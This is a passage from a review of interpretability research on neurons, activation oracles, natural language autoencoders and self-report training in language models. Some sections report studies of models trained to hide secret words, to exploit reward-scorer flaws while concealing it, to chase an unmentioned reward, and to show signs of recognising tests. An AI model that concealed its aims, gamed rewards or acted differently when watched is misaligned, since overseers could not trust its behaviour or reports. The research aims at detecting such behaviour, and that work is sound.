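Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons come from a process he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually expands what it detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked its least readable neurons, he found that they had expanded to related features in the same way.

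The superposition hypothesis predicts that concepts are grouped in a neuron mostly arbitrarily, so a list of what activates the neuron doesn't reveal its role. Cammarata argues that these concepts are related, and that the relation shows what the network has learned.

The risk with this account, which Nisbett and Wilson would recognise, is that people are good at finding plausible connections after the fact, and a long enough chain of small steps could link almost any two concepts. Predicting a neuron's next offshoot partway through training, before it appears, would be a stronger test. Knowing a neuron's history also doesn't settle what its activation means in a given case. The "diy" neuron passes on a single number, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish a word containing "iy" from a home repair.

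### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

Many neurons in recent language models can output large positive or large negative numbers, and the two signs can mean different things. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's *poles* and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

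These numbers are very different from those of 2023. A study Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic also rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Part of the gap comes from what each study measured. The OpenAI study had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata estimated how many functions a pole has, which depends heavily on whether weak activations count. In one of his examples, a neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. It has one function if only strong activations count and several related ones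 otherwise, and the description "the Titanic" would predict its weaker activations badly.

Faulty tools also account for some of the gap. One tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it only analyzed the preceding text.

Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the share that look clean. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles, but would count as mixed in a study of whole neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists the lack of an agreed threshold among the reasons researchers stopped reading neurons directly, along with mixed meanings and readings that did not carry over from one study to the next. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the number, and says he included it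 because early reviewers wanted at least a rough figure.

The model, the tools and the definition all changed between the two studies, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure how much clearer the models have become. Separating the effects of these changes would require running the 2023 measure on Qwen3-32B and the new audit on GPT-2.

Mixed neurons are still easy to find in small models. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives three examples from a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third still scored 0.93 on an automated test of interpretability, so a neuron can score high and still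 respond to unrelated kinds of text. Three examples don't show how common such neurons are.

Some neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts only when judged by their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. Every time a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, so its inputs mix computer security with the Bible. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which the automated description of when it activates does not mention.

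In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view, but a clear output is only part of an explanation. For example, knowing that a neuron promotes "John" does not explain why the model was about to name the author of a Gospel.

### Why neurons might be natural units

The hidden neurons in the alarm network pass on their sums unchanged, so nothing in that network favours one set of axes over another. In a language model, each neuron transforms its own sum before passing it on, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other sets of axes.

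Suppose two neurons have input sums of 1 and −1. A ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU, the sums become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The result depends on the axes, so training may have a reason to align concepts with neurons. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no ReLU.

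*Complete or Sparse* (2026) supports this idea under stricter conditions. It proves that if activations cannot be negative and are penalized for the energy they use, the optimal solutions give each underlying variable its own neuron. But many neurons in recent language models can have negative activations, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

More direct evidence comes from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that published its first results on neuron circuits in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders used the output of the whole neuron block, after its weights have mixed the neurons' activations together, rather than the activations themselves. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller.

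The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the verb has to be "like", not "likes". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the most important ones, and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly. With a better way of estimating contributions, neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features, which require training a second model.

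The researchers also asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas first. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital, which match the groups Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

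These causal tests show that the model uses the intermediate step "Texas" and does not merely represent it. They are weaker evidence for the division into six groups, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and set aside the other 234. Changing the "state" group also left the model's top answer the same. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

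If neurons are natural units, transcoders might be rediscovering them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found many transcoder features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron and are active when it is. The remaining features varied from one training run to another, but they also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron matched. A clear list of neurons could therefore still leave out concepts that the network represents.

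The practical results are also mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The detection results fit the pattern Peng and colleagues described for sparse autoencoders, that methods trained for a known concept tend to detect it better.

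### Keeping only the strongest neurons

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion promised in Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

For every token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2.9 per cent. A neuron therefore makes most of its contribution to the model's predictions when it is strongly active, which is also when its role is easiest to describe. This gives Cammarata a reason to discount the weak activations that make the Titanic neuron look mixed.

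Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped activations with similar causes and uses into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely mentions the neuron's subject. If the neuron responds to Colorado, for example, using passages about Utah instead of random text would make the test harder.

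Two other tests were more demanding. In one, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token. Using these simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In the other, a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that missed what the neuron responds to probably could not have produced such text.

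These numbers all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on 28 November by a group called inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the strongest-neurons test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models (those without a router), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

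The number of neurons needed for each token still rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many for each token.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
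| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even for the model Goodfire tested, 7.8 per cent understates the share of neurons needed, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent.

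The reply also questions how selective expert neurons are. Suppose a router sends only sports text to one expert. A neuron there might respond to "pitch" in both football and music, but it never receives text about music, so it appears to respond only to the football meaning. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It concludes that much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting.

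The sorting is part of the model, so it still seems right to say that the neuron has one function whenever the model runs. But a description of the neuron alone does not fully explain this, because the router selects the kind of text the neuron receives. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The group has also announced a study that will label neurons to test the 90 per cent claim, which for now rests on Goodfire's own preliminary audits.

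### When every part has a name

*Media Monitor* summarises other researchers' strong objections to the essay. Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

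The companion paper tests the idea on a current model, which answers part of Potts's first complaint. His second complaint is harder to answer. Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent can both be roughly right because they measure different things, as a small network for the four alarms shows.

A network can follow the rule "at least two of four alarms" with six hidden neurons, one for each pair of alarms. The neuron for A and B computes A + B − 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both alarms are on and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up all six, and the network acts if the total is above 0.5. Every hidden neuron has exactly one job, so an audit would find all six clean, yet no neuron represents the count. The network implements Minsky's long formula. The same design for "at least ten of twenty alarms" would need 184,756 hidden neurons, one for each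 group of ten alarms, and every one of them could be labelled accurately.

In the earlier network with two mixed neurons, the output neuron computes the count itself. The output neuron in the new network computes the number of pairs that are on, which is 0, 0, 1, 3 or 6 as the number of alarms rises from zero to four. The count is therefore harder to find in the new network, even though its individual neurons are easier to read.

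Something similar happens in real models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that traced arithmetic to small sets of neurons, some of which detect whether a number in the sum falls within a certain range. Each of these neurons is easy to label, but addition appears in none of the labels, because the model adds by combining the neurons. The study itself searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. Such a search could group the six pair detectors, but someone would still have to recognise that together they respond to a count.

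The connections between neurons also need explaining. When Arora and colleagues tried to reduce subject-verb agreement to a set of these connections, they needed about 100,000 to preserve more than 80 per cent of the effect. Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of this work, so people would not have to read every connection. But the agents would have to summarise their findings in concepts people can follow, and the quality of the explanation would depend more on that summary than on the labels.

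The small circuits for a single behaviour are compatible with the large counts in the reply to Goodfire, because the tests differ in how much of the model's behaviour the remaining neurons must reproduce. In the grammar test, they only have to preserve a preference between two forms of a verb. Neurons outside the circuit are fixed at their average activations, which may still carry information the test sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 23-model study set the weaker neurons to zero, and the remaining neurons had to preserve predictions about text in general.

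Even general text may not include the cases that matter most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to Goodfire that people originally wanted interpretability so that they could explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, and the rise could be much larger on a few unusual prompts, where activations that are normally too weak to matter might determine what the model does.

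## The view that a network can be trained to put its own activations into words

Someone with an accurate label for every neuron still has to work out what the neurons represent together. A language model might be able to do this for its own activations, because it already has the concepts and has words for many of them. Minsky thought that each part of a mind has its own internal code, which the other parts can't interpret, but a copy of a network shares the original's code. In the alarm network, for instance, a copy's output neuron already contains the multipliers 0.6 and 0.8, which an outside observer would have to discover. So if researchers insert an activation from one run of a language model into a copy, the copy may describe it better than an outside tool could.

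### Asking a copy about an activation

The earliest methods of this kind needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take an activation from the network's residual stream and insert it in place of a word in a second prompt, which a copy of the network reads. The prompt might end with "The name of the city is", and the copy completes the sentence. The answers depend on details such as how much the researchers scale up the activation, probably because the copy was never trained with mid-layer activations in place of words. A later method, LatentQA, trained the copy on activations paired with matching questions and answers.

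Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made this training much broader. An activation oracle is a copy of a model that accepts activations together with a typed question. The prompt has a placeholder for each activation. After an early layer of the copy, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h keeps the direction of v but gives it a size the copy normally receives.

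The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions in the target model's prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and others were about whether a review was positive or a statement was true. In more than half, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the passage the activations came from. Researchers can generate this last kind of question from any text.

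Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Without training on activations from such models, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. It was still usually wrong, and it often answered when its confidence was low because it had not been trained to express doubt.

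### An autoencoder that writes English

Researchers can train an oracle only on activations whose contents they already know, and it answers only the questions people think to ask. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced a sparse autoencoder's list of features with a few short passages of English.

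The method uses two modified copies of the target model:

- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes a description of it.
- The *reconstructor* is a copy cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a guess at the original activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the guess, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

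L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this loss with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose a verbalizer described the two hidden values of the alarm network, and all sixteen inputs were equally common. The count c has a variance of 1, and the difference d between A and B has a variance of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A description that gave only the count would explain 1 of that 1.5 and score 0.67. One that also gave the difference would score 1.

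Training has two stages. The first is supervised, because an unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations at the break, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the lists. This stage typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

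The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer tries out different descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write those from which the reconstructor can recover the activation more closely. The reconstructor improves through ordinary training at the same time. A penalty stops the verbalizer from straying too far from how it first wrote. By the end, the variance explained was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became better at revealing facts the researchers could check, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

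### Changing a rhyme and finding a fault

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. The description of its activation at the line break, before it writes the second line, already mentions a rabbit. To test whether this plan affects the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the other endings were garbled.

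This is a causal test, but a push towards "mouse" might make that word more likely in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became more common, even though the edit named no number for the model to repeat. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

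The most convincing example involved a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions included "Russian" before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

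The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that training had taught the model to look for signs of a user's native language. They could check this without relying on the descriptions, so they searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. It is hard to think of a question for an oracle that would have led them to this cause.

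Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes a test in which an AI agent had to discover a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model on fake documents about flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and then to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. With an autoencoder, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools.

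### Why nothing forces the descriptions to be true

The reconstructor can recover an activation from a false description, as long as the description identifies that activation. For example, a verbalizer for the alarm network could write "three sheep and one goat" whenever c is 3 and d is 1. The reconstructor would learn this code and recover both hidden values exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs produced garbled text even as the variance explained went up.

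To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, when the researchers had another model check the descriptions' claims about the text the target model was reading, it found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

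The descriptions were more reliable about a passage's general theme than about names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and look for other evidence before trusting them.

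The rate of confabulation may not stay flat elsewhere. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training made descriptions more useful but also added more and more unsupported details. Its alternative, Flow-NLA, scores a description by the whole range of activations that would fit it instead of by a single best guess. In three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead have one model recover the source text from an activation and a separate model answer questions about that text. People can inspect the intermediate text, but they can learn little from it about what the original model was doing with what it read.

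Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify what an activation represents without explaining its role, which is a more basic problem than invented details. In the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second gives any information about its role in reaching the answer. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, training would not favor the second.

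The alarm network has the same problem. Describing the difference between A and B raises the score from 0.67 to 1, although that difference does not affect the network's output. Adding "the network acts because of the count" would not raise the score further, even though it is true. The score measures how much of an activation a description captures, including parts that do not affect the output.

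The most important claims are also the hardest to check. Anthropic reports that on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic reduced these signs or left them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that the underlying state might track artificial wording or the benchmark's format, which would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested. They also argue that the edit in the reward experiment may act like an extra sentence in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the state affects the choice but not that the state is a belief.

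Šekrst and Geld are right about the training objective, but the case for the method doesn't rest on reconstruction alone. The language-switching descriptions led researchers to faulty data that anyone with access could inspect. Šekrst and Geld would answer that such checks are missing where people need them most, since a real model with a hidden aim comes with no record of that aim. In such cases, a description is a lead to follow up, and the lack of one isn't evidence that the model is harmless.

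The method also has practical limits. Each autoencoder reads a single layer, and in the planted-secret test, versions trained on a later layer did not mention the motive. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which phrase. A model may also hold information it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

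### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A describer that is a language model can also answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with simple facts, such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly when trained with LatentQA to read the activations of a copy of itself, and did just as well when given only the original text and the question. The test therefore could not show that the activations contributed anything beyond the text.

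The researchers then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. The describer, which had not been trained on the biographies, got every question about them wrong. In a reversed test, only the describer was trained on the biographies. It still gave the invented facts as if they came from the target's activations, with accuracies between 12 and 50 per cent. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably due to chance.

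Karvonen and colleagues later got better results from broader training. They ran a similar test using biographies of invented people, with real foods, sports and countries as the answers. Their oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles had not been trained on the biographies, so they were extracting some information the target had learned, though most of their answers were wrong.

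These results complicate the case for using a copy. The copy may be unable to describe a concept that only the target has learned, and it may mention a concept it has learned even when the activation does not contain it. In the planted-secret test, Anthropic built the autoencoder from the secretive model itself, so the verbalizer's weights already held some knowledge of the fake documents. Because the target shares that knowledge, the verbalizer can still be used to find out what the model has learned, but it is harder to tell whether the target was using the knowledge at a particular moment.

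### Training a model's ordinary self-reports

Users normally ask a model about itself in plain text, without inserting any activations. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a model asked this way could accurately report preferences that nobody had described to it. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth, who is buying a flat. Each chooser had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. A flat's score was the weighted sum of its attributes, measured on a common scale, and Macbeth always chose the flat with the higher score.

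The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models were using. They also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so the models could not look back at their choices. Next, they trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

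The table gives the correlations between the stated weights and the ones the models used.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guess by the original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models serve the same purpose as the outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's work. Because the weights were random, a plausible theory of what people like in a flat was almost useless for guessing them, and the trained models did far better than such a theory would allow.

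Training on accurate reports also improved the models' accounts of 100 new characters, whose choices depended on the models' existing ideas. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because these characters' tastes were not random and common sense could help predict them. The models may have become better at expressing ordinary expectations as numbers. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection. They note that learning to make the choices may also have created a tendency to state the right weights, without any introspection when the model answers.

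In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of interpretability experiments. The models had to say what kind of text activates a feature, what happens to an answer when an activation from another run replaces the original, and whether removing a hint from a question changes the answer. Qwen3-8B learned to predict the exact outcome of activation-replacement experiments on itself 64 per cent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted the same experiments on Qwen 54 per cent of the time. On the hint task, the scores were 83 per cent for Qwen and 58 per cent for Llama. Without this training, Qwen was right less than 10 per cent of the time on either task.

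Llama-3.1-8B also needed less training data to describe its own features than Qwen needed to describe them. When trained on 0.8 per cent of the available features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own, lower final score.

However, the explainer did not have to be the same model as the target to have this advantage. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features as well as the model itself did. A much larger Llama did worse, but it improved when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. An explainer does better when it represents information the way the target does, which fits the argument for using a copy. For features, the training answers were machine-written labels, so an explainer can learn the mistakes in them.

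*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) removes the need for such labels. The researchers give a small model ten sentences and add a chosen direction to its activations during a random one. They train the model to identify that sentence, then test whether it can compare the strengths of two such additions, which it was not trained to do. The model can't tell from the text which sentence is correct, so it has to use its altered activations. This is a clean test of access to an internal state, but locating a disturbance requires much less than explaining a decision.

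Training may also give a model a new ability to report its internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that a model could learn to name an artificially added pain state without error, but without that training it reported the state barely more often than in matched controls. Success after training shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model's everyday statements use it.

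### Do trained reports only sound right?

A model trained to explain itself may learn what good explanations sound like and produce them without using the internal state they describe. Tests with random weights and randomly placed disturbances answer the simplest version of this objection well, because sounding plausible doesn't help a model guess them. But they don't rule out that the model has learned to choose in a certain way and, separately, to report choosing that way. Its reports would then be accurate without depending on the process behind its choices.

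Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this difference in the weights. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by characters like Macbeth but never on reports, so it could not have learned the style of reports from the training. Early on, its choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, those figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

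The researchers then taught the early and late versions about new characters, using small sets of added weights. For each set, they estimated how much each part of it contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were around layer 38. In the inaccurate models, choosing depended most on layer 49, while reporting still depended most on layer 38.

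To check these estimates causally, they switched on only the added weights that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of that behaviour. This supports the idea that the models' choices and reports rely on some of the same stored preferences.

The evidence is stronger for groups of models than for individual ones, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model that stored the report separately. The preferences are also far simpler than most reasons for a decision, since they consist of five numbers that the researchers chose. Even so, under the same full training, models with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned to make the choices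 but not to report the preferences accurately. When the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate, possibly because the preferences then lay early enough in the network for later layers to put them into words.

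## Are the abstractions that researchers extract the ones the network uses?

The views described so far differ on where to find a network's abstractions: in parts that people designed, in an autoencoder's dictionary, in single neurons or in a trained description. Most of the evidence for them is that a method returns something readable, and the result passes a test, such as predicting when a neuron will be active or changing an answer in the expected direction. Sceptics reply that a wrong explanation could pass the same tests. Several incompatible explanations may fit one network equally well, or the network may have no compact concept for an explanation to name. In either case, nobody would have a settled answer to check the network's account of itself against.

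### One small network, 45,000 explanations

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, a rule called XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every possible explanation instead of stopping at the first one that worked.

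The researchers deleted every combination of parts from the network, ran what was left, and found 85 circuits that still followed the rule perfectly. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The average circuit had 536 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building XOR out of gates and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates when values were swapped between runs. Both algorithms matched the network, and they found 159 ways of mapping them onto it.

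A single neuron can have more than one correct interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds up alarms A and B, so that its output is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if we treat any output above 0.5 as "yes", and "A and B" if we put the cut-off at 1.5. Both labels are correct for every input. We would not have to choose between them if we could describe the neuron as a count, so some of the ambiguity comes from allowing only yes-or-no concepts. That restriction does not explain the 85 circuits, which exist because several subsets of the network can each perform the whole computation.

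Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several rules at once reduced the number, at least up to four rules. Language models are much larger, but they also use the same weights for a vast number of tasks, and nobody knows whether the effect of many tasks outweighs the effect of size. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why it would.

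The totals overstate the disagreement about concepts, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the algorithm. A circuit that works alone also may not be one that the full network relies on. Even so, two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

### Concepts in pieces

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that ordinary training often produces no unified concept for researchers to find. They call the alternative a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for different contexts, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. For example, a network might use one group of neurons to count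 alarms on weekdays and another at weekends. The explanation "it counts the alarms" would predict everything the network does, even though the network contains no single count.

The main evidence is a pair of networks that produce identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while software varied the small networks behind them. The researchers made the second by giving a network with the same layout random weights and training it in the usual way to reproduce the skull.

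Every hidden neuron also outputs a number for each position, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden neurons show irregular patchworks, and the left and right halves match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the copy, changing a single weight almost always breaks the symmetry and distorts the image.

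The alarm network's neurons look muddled until someone turns the axes. Kumar and colleagues think the choice of axes is unlikely to explain why the copy looks muddled, because the copy contains fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the copy's image still lost its structure.

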